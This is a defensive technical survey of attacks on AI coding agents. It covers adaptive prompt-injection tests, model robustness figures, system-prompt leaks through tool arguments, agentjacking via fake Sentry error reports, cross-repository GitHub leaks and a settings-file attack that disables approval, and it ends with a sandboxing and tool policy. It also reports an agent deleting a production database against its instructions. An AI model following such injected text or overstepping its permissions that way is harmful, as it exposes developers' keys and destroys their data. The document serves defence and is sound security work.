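*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied adaptive tests to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. The defences included StruQ, a later version of SecAlign, the Protect AI classifier and several methods that only reword the prompt. In their original evaluations, attacks on most of them had success rates near zero. The researchers used automated search and human attackers to propose attacks, score the results and improve the best ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against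 most of the defences.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) found that defences that worked well against fixed attacks became much less effective once attackers adapted to them. Training Gemini on adaptive attacks made it more resistant, but not immune.

Training and classifiers can still be useful despite these results, because many real attackers have fewer advantages than a determined attacker who has many attempts and can see the outcome. Someone who leaves a malicious comment in a public issue tracker, for example, may never learn why it failed. But a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a skilled attacker. When a vendor reports such a rate, a buyer should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they had.

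CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how a model responds to clever wording, so an adaptive attacker would have to look for a gap in the policies, a bug in the interpreter or a developer who approves requests without reading them. These are familiar security problems that engineers can fix as they find them.

### Results for current models

Models have become much harder to hijack during 2026. Published tests use different attacks, numbers of attempts and safeguards, so comparisons are most meaningful between models in the same test.

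The clearest comparison for coding is in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, reports that adaptive attacks had a 0.41% success rate against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. VentureBeat reported a rate of 0% over 200 attempts for the older Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. A harder test could easily explain the higher rates for its successors, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was the safest of the three.

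OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests cover agents more broadly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI reports 99.79% robustness for GPT-6 Astra, or a failure rate of 0.21%. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Attempts and safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
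| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 0% | 200 attempts, safeguards off | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 indirect injection scenarios | 0.00% | 10 attempts per scenario, Auto Mode on | wunderwuzzi |
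| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, automated attacker | 3.77% | Average over attempts | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection, automated attacker | 0.21% | Average over attempts | OpenAI |

Other tests show the same trend. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

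Both companies released newer models in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a separate section on injection in agents, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A team choosing between current models should compare the two cards and check whether each figure is for coding.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test Opus 5 in Auto Mode on 72 scenarios, each run 10 times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Even if every attempt were independent, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.4%. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. wunderwuzzi built an attack for this target and succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts. Because the sample was small and covered one chosen attack, that figure isn't an estimate of the average risk,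 but it does show that a skilled person could get past all three of Anthropic's layers within weeks of the model's release. wunderwuzzi advises users to keep running the agent in isolation and to monitor it, whether or not Auto Mode is on.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It tests whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate a system during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only benchmark known to have attacked the model successfully. The company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, and a success on a business task doesn't show how often the model would fail in a code repository.

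How the agent interacts with the computer can matter more than which model it uses. When testers moved from the coding environment to a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. Those results are for an older model, but they suggest that a tool combining a shell with control of a browser or desktop can be vulnerable to injections on the screen even if its model scores well in coding tests.

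They also show why every success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The actual figure was lower even after 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, a difference that an average can hide. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports how often its model withstands every attempt as an attacker's budget grows. Its main injection figure for Astra is an average per query, which is less informative about persistent attacks.

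An attacker may not need to target the same person repeatedly, because a comment in a popular project's issue tracker can reach thousands of agents, each working for a different developer. At Astra's 0.21% failure rate, an attack as strong as those in OpenAI's test would succeed about 21 times in 10,000 sessions. TechRepublic rightly cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a real breach, which also depends on how often agents encounter an attack and what they can access. The risk to an individual developer from one comment may be small, but the attacker needs to find a useful key on only a few of those 21 workstations.

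## Preventing prompt leaks

A model that resists prompt injection can still reveal its hidden context, because anyone can install a coding tool and question it on their own machine. The system prompt is usually the same in every copy, so one successful extraction exposes the prompt that all users share. Data from a developer's session, such as a settings file the agent has read, can leak only from that session but is often more valuable to an attacker.

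### What can leak and how it gets out

A coding tool's hidden context can hold four kinds of material that an outsider might want:

- the system prompt
- tool descriptions
- internal rules, such as which commands need approval
- credentials, which enter the context when the agent opens a settings file or a command prints a key

This material can leave by several routes, and a filter that reads only the agent's chat replies would miss most of them:

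| Route | How the material gets out | What a filter on chat replies sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | The model quotes or paraphrases it to the user | The text, though a translation may get past |
| Tool-call argument | The model copies it into a request to an outside tool | Nothing |
| Subagent | A subagent discloses its instructions to the main agent | Nothing, unless the main agent repeats them |
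| Client package | The maker ships the prompt inside the program, and somebody reads the file | Nothing, because the model isn't involved |

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that three of these routes worked on Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers asked for its system prompt, it printed all 6,973 tokens. Its subagents refused the same request at first, but disclosed their prompts after the researchers told the main agent to use an extraction strategy on them. The researchers compared one subagent's extracted prompt with text that someone else had recovered by decompiling the Claude Code package. The wording differed, but the rules were the same. Training the model to refuse can't stop people from recovering the prompt from the package, because it is in a file on the customer's disk.

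### Telling the model to keep a secret

The easiest defence to add is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random 16-character code and a detailed order never to disclose it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and succeeded with 296. Another 50 were still pending and 17 had been dropped, so the study doesn't show that any model is safe. A single disclosure counted as a success and the code had no obvious value, so the result also doesn't show how often a model would give away a real key.

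In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 deployed applications on six commercial platforms. On every platform, more than 80% of the applications leaked their system prompts. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against disclosure, but this figure doesn't show whether such instructions make leaks less likely, because it excludes the applications that didn't leak.

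To measure the effect directly, Zheng and colleagues gave four models system prompts whose text they knew, then compared what an attacker extracted with the original. A score of 1 would indicate that the two had the same meaning. For the "attack-aware" defence, they gave the model descriptions of known extraction techniques and instructions for responding to each.

| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
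|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain instruction reduced extraction quality by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction made the result slightly worse. These are reductions in a similarity score, so they don't mean that 18.4% fewer attacks would succeed.

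In a larger test, Zheng and colleagues used a program to question 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts on each. It chose among 28 prepared techniques and favoured those that had already worked on the same model. The researchers couldn't see the true prompts, so they judged success by consistency. They scored how similar the extracted text was when a technique was repeated, and how similar it was across different techniques. They counted an extraction as successful if the two scores averaged at least 0.7, and it succeeded on all 41 models.

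Some checks support the method. For example, the text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI published. But a model can be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named a developer other than their own, and 68% of the recovered prompts contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model could produce from its training without copying anything. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word for word. The test shows that every model would give a stable account of its instructions, but it doesn't show that every prompt leaked in full.

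Yang and colleagues suggest that written defensive instructions fail because the model's attention shifts away from them and towards the attacker's request as it begins its reply. Their remedy, AREA, adds a trained sequence of numbers after the instruction to draw attention back to it. AREA resisted leaks as well as the best existing defences and did less harm to normal use. However, training it requires access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot use it.

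A maker can also look for suspicious patterns across several requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) proposes AdvGuard, a detector that links related questions instead of judging each one alone. This could catch someone who extracts a prompt piece by piece. The detector would have less evidence in most of the cases that Zheng and colleagues report, where 33 of the 41 models answered a single direct question about themselves.

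### Leaks through tool arguments

Developers have mostly trained models to resist direct requests for the prompt. *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (Xie, Luo et al., 2025) studies a less obvious route. The latest version of the paper, retitled *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, calls it ToolLeak. When a model calls a tool, it has to write a value for each argument. An attacker can define a tool with an argument for which the agent's own instructions look like the natural value, and the model may fill it in as routinely as it would a file name.

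A leak by this route needs five things:

1. The hidden material is in the model's context.
2. The agent is connected to a tool that the attacker controls.
3. The tool's definition includes an argument that calls for internal material.
4. The model selects the tool and fills in the argument without refusing.
5. The harness sends the argument to the tool without checking it for secrets.

Removing any one of these stops the leak. An attacker can steal a maker's system prompt without targeting another user by installing the agent, connecting their own MCP server and reading the tool call's argument in the approval window or the server's log.

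Xie and colleagues tested this on Cline, Cursor, Trae, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. They first built simulations of the six agents, using system prompts from a public collection as the reference. The text ToolLeak recovered had an average similarity to the reference of 0.891 to 0.958, depending on the agent. Older extraction methods scored below 0.70. Many of the answers they produced were refusals or loose fragments, yet such answers often scored above 0.5, so a middling similarity score is weak evidence of a leak. The same caution applies to scores in *Just Ask*, although that study used a different model to compare texts.

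The researchers then tested the real products with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Cursor's Composer 1 and Windsurf's SWE-1.5. Not every agent offered every model, so they tested 25 agent-model combinations. Because they didn't have the true prompts to compare against, they pooled every distinct sentence that any method recovered and measured each method's share of the pool. They made 10 attempts per combination and kept the one that leaked most. ToolLeak recovered the largest share in 18 of the 25 combinations.

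Of the other seven combinations, five leaked nothing under any method, and four of those five used GPT-5. But GPT-5 in Cline leaked everything in the pool, so a resistant model isn't enough in every harness. In the remaining two, Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out most or all of the leak through arguments but leaked much of the prompt in ordinary chat.

These results show that prompts can leak through tool arguments. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so a buyer can't use the results to estimate how much a current tool would leak.

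### How recovered prompts helped attackers run commands

In the second phase, Xie and colleagues used the leaked prompts to make the agents run a command of the attacker's choice. The user made a harmless request for a maze game. A malicious tool's description led the agent to call that tool first, and the tool then returned an instruction to run the command as part of a supposed setup. The leaked prompts gave the researchers the exact name of each agent's command tool and a format to imitate, and helped them avoid wording that would trigger a refusal.

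This obtained command execution on all six agents in their older releases. The researchers later repeated the test on newer releases of every agent except Copilot, which had stopped accepting new individual subscribers. The share of successful attempts shows how much changed:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5, older release | Sonnet 4.5, newer release | Opus 4.7, newer release | Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer release |
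|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not offered |

Cursor and Claude Code now show the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the misleading description no longer reaches it. Xie and colleagues consider this redesign the decisive defence. The Sonnet 4.5 results support this view, because the model stayed the same and the attack failed far more often only in the redesigned agents. But Opus 4.7 also resisted every attempt in Cline and Windsurf, which still showed full descriptions, so the redesign was not needed to stop the attack in those tests. Each figure comes from at most 10 attempts, and an attack with a true success rate of 26% would have about a 5% chance of failing all 10.

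Xie and colleagues' results don't show how much the leaked prompts contributed to their two-part attack. They compared it with four attacks that put everything in the tool's description, but didn't run the same two-part attack without the leaked prompts.

### Whether a system prompt is worth hiding

OWASP says a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. When a leaked prompt exposes a password or lets somebody exceed their permissions, the underlying mistake was storing the password there or relying on the model to enforce the permissions. In its 2026 entry on Hidden Context Exposure, OWASP goes further and, as Invicti quotes it, tells developers to assume that all "hidden context is discoverable".

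Others think the disclosure itself does harm. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property, and every leaked prompt they examined contained enough of the application's logic for someone to copy it. Of these prompts, 4.7% also revealed private documents and 5.1% revealed details of tools and workflows. Alibaba and Baidu, which run two of the platforms, rated the leaks medium-severity vulnerabilities.

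Leaked rules may also help an attacker plan. Zheng and colleagues see prompt extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a longer attack, since a prompt can reveal when a model refuses and what exceptions it allows. Yang and colleagues cite a Windsurf flaw that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to abuse a URL-reading tool and send out a settings file. They don't cite a fix for the flaw.

Makers differ on whether they publish their system prompts. xAI has published Grok's on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are open source, so anyone can read their prompts in the code. The makers of Cursor, Devin and Replit don't publish theirs, but Serpa and colleagues point to public collections that contain them, along with those of more than 30 other AI products. Xie and colleagues used one such collection as the reference for their leak test.

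OWASP's position is the safer one for anyone designing or reviewing a coding tool. A maker may still have commercial reasons to hide its prompt, and secrecy may slow an attacker down, but every protection should still work if the prompt becomes public. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI already have to meet that standard because their prompts are public.

### Keeping credentials out of context

Keeping credentials out of prompts should come first, because a stolen key works immediately and a model can't disclose a key it never received. Yang and colleagues found access secrets, such as API keys and private service addresses, in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had put a mapping service's key in the system prompt.

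Those figures come from chat applications and agents on general hosting platforms. In a coding tool, keys are more likely to enter through files and command output, so the rate could be very different. Xie and colleagues cite some evidence from a setting closer to the developer's workstation, a survey of 67,057 MCP servers in public registries that found leaked credentials in the registries' configuration entries.

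A model can still see and reveal a secret that is labelled confidential. *AgentSecBench* (2026) distinguishes defences that only mark sensitive text from those that delete it before the model sees it. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, Eric (2026) put an invented company policy in four places: the system prompt, a block marked as developer instructions, a retrieved document and a tool description. The model revealed at least two of the policy's three facts in 19 of 20 extraction attempts, and the position made almost no difference. The experiment used one small model with five attempts per position, but its results fit those of the larger studies.

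On the example workstation, the developer can keep all three credentials away from the model:

- The settings file gets a dummy cloud key while the agent works. If the project has to call the cloud service, a separate program adds the real key after the request has left the agent.
- The SSH key stays outside the folders that the agent's processes can read, since setting up the project doesn't require it.
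- The GitHub token stays in a program that performs approved pushes and returns only the result.

Even if the agent's file-reading tool blocks a settings file that contains keys, a shell command can print it. The harness should also search each tool's output for known keys and replace them before adding the output to the context. This search will miss keys that the harness doesn't recognise or that a program has encoded, so it is a backup to storing keys where the agent can't access them.

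If a real key does get in, it stays in the context, so the developer should end the session and replace the key.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

Any rule that matters for security should hold even if the attacker has read it and the model ignores it. Zheng and colleagues found that the instructions for one Claude Code subagent forbid it to force-push to a project's main branch, which can overwrite other people's work. The developer should also turn on branch protection on GitHub, which rejects such a push whatever the model does. An attacker who reads the leaked rule then gains very little.

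Written rules can still reduce mistakes. Trae's and Cline's prompts restricted commands from outside sources, and Xie and colleagues think this helped. Cursor's prompt had no comparable rule. With GPT-5 on the older releases, their attack succeeded 20% of the time in Trae and Cline and 90% in Cursor. With Sonnet 4, though, it succeeded every time in both Cline and Cursor, so written rules alone can't be relied on to stop an attack.

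The version of Cline that Xie and colleagues describe gave the model too much responsibility for approving commands. When a user turned on automatic approval, the model filled in a yes-or-no field to indicate whether each command still needed the user's consent. An attacker who had misled the model about a command could also get it to fill in "no". The harness should make that decision from the command itself, using rules that the model can't change.

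A separate safety check is equally weak if the main model can overrule it. When Xie and colleagues attacked an older release of Claude Code, a smaller guard model flagged the command as an injection, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. The attack failed in every test of the newer release, but any harness that uses a guard model should still block flagged commands instead of passing the warning to the main model as advice.

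### Checking what the agent sends to outside tools

Free-text arguments are the easiest place to hide a leak, so a tool should have as few as possible. A tool that opens an issue needs only the issue's number, and the harness can reject anything else. A search tool needs some text, but a limit of 200 characters would stop it from sending a 7,000-token prompt in one call. The limit wouldn't stop a cloud key, which is much shorter, or a prompt sent in many small pieces.

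Someone should also read each outside tool's definition before connecting it, and again when it changes. A definition that requests the agent's instructions is suspicious, since a tool such as an issue tracker doesn't need them. Automated scanning is less dependable. Xie and colleagues tested their ToolLeak description against an injection classifier and a detector of unnatural language, and neither flagged it. Two scanners designed for MCP tools, Agent-Scan and MCP Safety Scanner, flagged the command-execution attack on all six agents, but the researchers hadn't tried to disguise it.

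Before each tool call, the harness can compare the arguments with the system prompt and known keys. This catches direct copies, but a model can easily disguise a secret. *The Framing Gap* (2026) planted a fake secret in an agent's context and tested whether text from an outsider could get it into a tool call. An attack counted only if the secret leaked with the poisoned text but not with a clean version. A guard that decoded the output before checking it failed every time against a simple letter-substitution code it hadn't been built to handle. Attacks also succeeded 32.5% of the time against an agent protected by SecAlign, a training-based defense.

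Controls that don't depend on recognising the secret are stronger. *The Framing Gap* recommends restricting where data can go or separating the agent from the tool that sends it. *Silent Egress* (2026) proposes tracking provenance, much as CaMeL does. The harness labels text from untrusted sources, such as a fetched web page, and passes the label to any tool-call argument that the text influences. Before a labelled argument reaches a sensitive point, such as a network request, the harness can block the call, ask the user or log it. But everything in a coding agent's context can influence everything the model writes next, so after the agent reads one web page, strict tracking would label nearly every later call and the developer would face constant questions. Tracking is therefore most practical when a separate subagent, like CaMeL's reader, handles the untrusted text and returns only short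 answers in a fixed form.

### Planting markers and replacing exposed keys

A marker string is a unique, meaningless piece of text that a defender places in hidden context to detect when that context leaks. A team can put a separate marker in the system prompt, each tool description and the project's private instructions. The harness then searches chat replies, tool arguments and logs for the markers. Because each marker is different, an alert shows which material leaked.

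Searching for the exact marker can miss leaks. In Eric's test, the marker appeared unchanged in 10 of the 20 extraction attempts. In nine others, the model revealed the policy but put a backslash before each underscore in the marker, so a search for the original string found nothing. Markers should contain only letters and digits, and the harness should strip formatting before it searches. Even then, the search will miss a leak if the model paraphrases the surrounding text and leaves the marker out. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) points out another gap, in which an agent leaks a credential a little at a time over many turns. The harness can look for this by joining a session's outgoing messages before searching them, but a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

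A fake credential can reveal leaks through routes that the harness doesn't monitor. The developer puts a cloud key with no permissions in a decoy file and asks the cloud provider to report any attempt to use it. If a thief gets the file and tries the key, the provider alerts the developer.

When any of these alarms goes off, the team should assume that everything in that session's context has leaked, including any real keys. It should disable those keys before investigating how the leak happened. It should also issue new ones and confirm that the old ones no longer work. Deleting a key from the prompt or the log doesn't help, because the attacker's copy still works until the provider revokes the key. The provider's access records will show whether anyone used the key in the meantime. This goes faster if the team already has a list of the keys each agent session can read.

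## Limiting what tools can do

Keeping keys out of the context protects the keys, but the agent can still do damage with its tools. A single shell command can erase a week's work without touching a secret. Tool misuse happens in four main ways:

- The agent chooses a suitable tool but gives it a wrong argument, such as the path of a folder it should leave alone.
- A tool's description or result contains text that steers the agent's next call.
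- The agent makes several calls that are each harmless but do damage together.
- The model makes a bad decision on its own, with no attacker involved.

A defender has to plan for harmful series of tool calls as well as single calls with bad paths, because a check that rejects a bad path will pass a series of calls in which every path is fine.

### Wrong arguments and how eight agents checked them

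A file-reading tool with the wrong path can open an SSH key instead of a README, so the harness has to check the arguments the model supplies. *Takedown* gives the most detailed evidence of how well harnesses do this. Lee and colleagues first listed each agent's tools and the places where outsiders' text could enter. They then used a proxy to record the messages between each agent and its model, studied the source code of the open-source agents, and reverse-engineered some of the others. Two products ran partly on their vendors' servers, so the researchers could only observe how those parts behaved.

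They considered two attackers. One controls files inside the project folder. The other can only publish something, such as a web page, that the agent might fetch. The study found 15 security issues, and most were gaps in ordinary checks:

| What the harness should check | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Reading files outside the project folder | Three agents did it without asking |
| Writing files outside the project folder | One agent did it without asking |
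| Symbolic links, which are files that point to another location | Nearly every agent with file tools followed them out of the project |
| Special characters that join several shell commands into one line | Two agents always asked the user, four missed some, two checked none |
| Calls to tools that the user had turned off | Two agents ran them anyway |
| User approval for shell commands | Six agents asked by default, one let the model decide, one didn't ask |

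One agent kept a list of approved commands but only checked whether an approved name appeared somewhere in the line, so a harmful command could get through if it contained the name of a harmless one. Programmers know how to fix errors like this, and the fix doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

When the paper appeared, vendors had fixed two of the 15 issues and assigned them CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known flaws. Two or three more duplicated earlier reports (the paper's text and table give different numbers). Vendors considered some other findings intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the attack by opening the page or project. The study dates from 2025 and its products are anonymous, so buyers can't look up a current tool in it, but they can repeat its checks, most of which take a few minutes.

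### Poisoned descriptions and results

A tool can receive valid arguments and still return text that misleads the agent. Misleading text can also appear in the tool's description, as in the maze-game attack by Xie and colleagues. Results are harder to control than descriptions, because a trustworthy tool may return text that anyone could have written.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which the company calls agentjacking. It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website sends its reports with a key that is visible in the page's source code by design, so a stranger can use the same key to send a false report. The attack goes like this:

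1. The attacker sends a fake error report that includes a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
3. The agent collects the report through Sentry's MCP server and takes the command for guidance.
4. The agent runs the command, which downloads and starts the attacker's package under the developer's account.

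The package can then read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and anything else the account can access. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet's other numbers are harder to interpret. It found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys, but these keys are supposed to be public, and the count doesn't measure how many of the organisations connect an agent to Sentry. Tenet's post says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing". According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test package, and *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports over 100 real-world targets. If the two press accounts are right, the attack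 worked at many real organisations, not only in a laboratory. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if people believe those accounts.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry declined to fix the root cause and added a filter for one specific string. The same weakness affects any service that passes text from the public to an agent, so a team has to put its protections on the agent itself.

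A malicious page can also attack the tool itself rather than the model. Many coding tools now include a browser, which the agent uses to preview a web application or read documentation. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever Security found flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Each maker had given its browser abilities that an ordinary browser would never allow a web page. *EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution and File Theft* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that, between them, the flaws let attackers run code, steal files and display a false address in the address bar.

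In VS Code and Codex, a single file could read a developer's whole disk, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex and Claude Desktop*. Both tools were still unpatched on 29 October 2026, so it is safer to check for an update before opening unfamiliar pages or files in the built-in browser. KIberblick judged Forever Security's technical account clear enough to follow, though the company sells monitoring for AI agents. Better model training would help little against such flaws, since much of the harm happens inside the browser.

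### Harmless calls that do harm together

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an agent could leak private data using only trusted tools. The user had a public repository, where anyone can open an issue, and several private ones. The attacker put instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the attacker's issue and copied data from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one. The pull request included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

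Reading an issue, reading a file and opening a pull request are all normal uses of GitHub. The user's account had permission for each, and GitHub's server worked as designed, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Invariant Labs' remedy is a rule in the harness that limits an agent to one repository per session. The harness checks each call against earlier ones, so it would have stopped the agent at its first request to a private repository.

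Fernandez (2026) argues in *Agent Control Protocol* that a checker examining each request in isolation can't enforce a rule that depends on what happened earlier. His proposed system keeps a ledger of the agent's actions, so suspicious signs accumulate and affect later decisions. A team can get much of the benefit with a few simple rules, such as blocking uploads for the rest of a session once the agent has read a private file.

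A sequence of tool calls can also bypass the approval prompt. In one of Lee and colleagues' attacks, a web page contained instructions for the agent to edit a settings file in the project folder. The harness allowed the edit without an approval prompt because agents are expected to edit project files. But the edited setting controlled whether the agent needed approval, so the agent's next call ran the attacker's command without a prompt.

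Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent six months looking for combinations like this and disclosed them in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he found more than 30 flaws in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. The flaws let attackers combine prompt injection with legitimate features of the programming environment to steal data or run code. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI programming environment he tested. Twenty-four of the flaws had received CVE identifiers, which catalogue flaws whether or not the maker has fixed them. Makers reviewing an agent should also review the older features around it, such as automatic previews and startup settings, because these were safe enough only when nobody but the developer could change the files that control them.

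### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, which held live records, although the customer had told it to make no changes. That instruction was only text in the agent's context. The agent had a working connection to the database, and nothing outside the model stopped it from deleting the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

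In 2026, an agent destroyed live infrastructure using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform suits coding agents because a short command replaces many manual steps, but one command can also remove every server and database it manages. Terraform normally lists what it will delete before it starts, so a person who reads the list has a chance to object.

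Models can also do harm outside their own user's systems. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model attacked a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. The test allowed internet access, so only the model's own judgement could have stopped it from attacking outside projects.

The defence has to act on the tool call, whatever led the model to make it. A detector for malicious text would not have prevented the two deletions, because neither involved malicious text.

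### A tool policy for the example workstation

A policy for getting the unfamiliar repository running can take six steps, starting with those that remove a danger entirely and ending with those that depend on human attention.

**1. Removing unneeded tools.** The agent needs the shell and the file editor for this job, and probably the web tool for documentation. It doesn't need the issue tracker at the start, so the developer disconnects it, along with any built-in browser and other MCP servers. The harness also has to refuse calls to removed tools itself, so that it is safe with any provider's interface. Lee and colleagues found that Anthropic's interface didn't check a requested tool's name against the list the agent had supplied, while those of OpenAI, Gemini and Grok did.

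**2. Separating reading from writing and sending.** If the agent gets stuck and needs the issue tracker, a subagent reads it. Like CaMeL's reader, the subagent can't act on what it reads, and it returns only a short answer in a fixed form, such as a version number.

**3. Check arguments.** For files, the harness follows any symbolic links and confirms that the real location is inside the project folder. It refuses edits to files that control the agent, including its settings and list of MCP servers. It splits each shell command line into separate commands and asks the developer about any line it can't interpret.

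Some of these checks already exist. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, has a script that can inspect and block shell commands before Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and several other agents run them. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its MCP server's calls for credentials when they involve public repositories. This scan would catch a token in a pull request but would not have caught the salary in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary doesn't resemble a credential.

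Argument checks are weakest for commands that run other people's code, such as one that installs the project's dependencies.

**4. Restrict network destinations.** The harness allows the package registry, the site that hosts the repository and the documentation site, and blocks everything else. The restriction has to cover every tool that can make a request. Lee and colleagues sent data out of one agent through its diagram viewer, which loaded an image from an outside address without asking for approval. Data can also leave through an approved site if the agent can post material there that outsiders can read.

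**5. Sandbox execution.** Commands run in an isolated environment that contains the project folder but none of the developer's other files. The setup script can change or break the project, but it can't read the SSH key.

**6. Irreversible actions require approval.** The harness requests approval before it deletes data that has no other copy, publishes anything, pushes code or changes a live system. Reading a project file or running a test in the sandbox doesn't require approval.

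The table applies these steps to the incidents. Its entries are inferences from how each incident worked, because the published accounts don't include reruns with each step in place. IDEsaster covers too many different flaws for a single entry, so the settings-file attack by Lee and colleagues represents that type.

| Step | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unneeded tools | The browser flaws, if the browser was off; the GitHub leak, if the agent couldn't open pull requests | Agentjacking, because fixing errors requires a shell |
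| Separate reading from writing and sending | The GitHub leak; agentjacking, if the reader returned only fixed fields; the Replit deletion, if access to live data was read-only | The browser flaws, which give a page abilities of its own |
| Check arguments | The GitHub leak, with a one-repository rule; the settings-file attack | Agentjacking, unless the rule blocked all unfamiliar packages |
| Restrict network destinations | Theft of keys through agentjacking; the attack in the UK test, if the project's site wasn't on the list | The GitHub leak, because the data went to GitHub; the Replit deletion |
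| Sandbox execution | Theft of keys through agentjacking, if the sandbox held no keys | The GitHub leak, because the MCP server acted outside the sandbox; the Terraform deletion, if the sandbox held the cloud credentials |
| Require approval | The Replit and Terraform deletions, if somebody read the prompt | The settings-file attack, which turned approval off |

Agentjacking is the hardest of these to block outright. Developers often install unfamiliar packages when they set up new projects, so a rule against such packages would stop useful work. Network limits and a sandbox let the package run but keep it from accessing valuable data or sending it out.

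### Why a sandbox needs both file and network limits

A sandbox that restricts only file access still lets a malicious script send anything it can read over the network. On the workstation, this includes the project, which may be private, and any keys left in it. The script can also download more code and use the machine to attack others.

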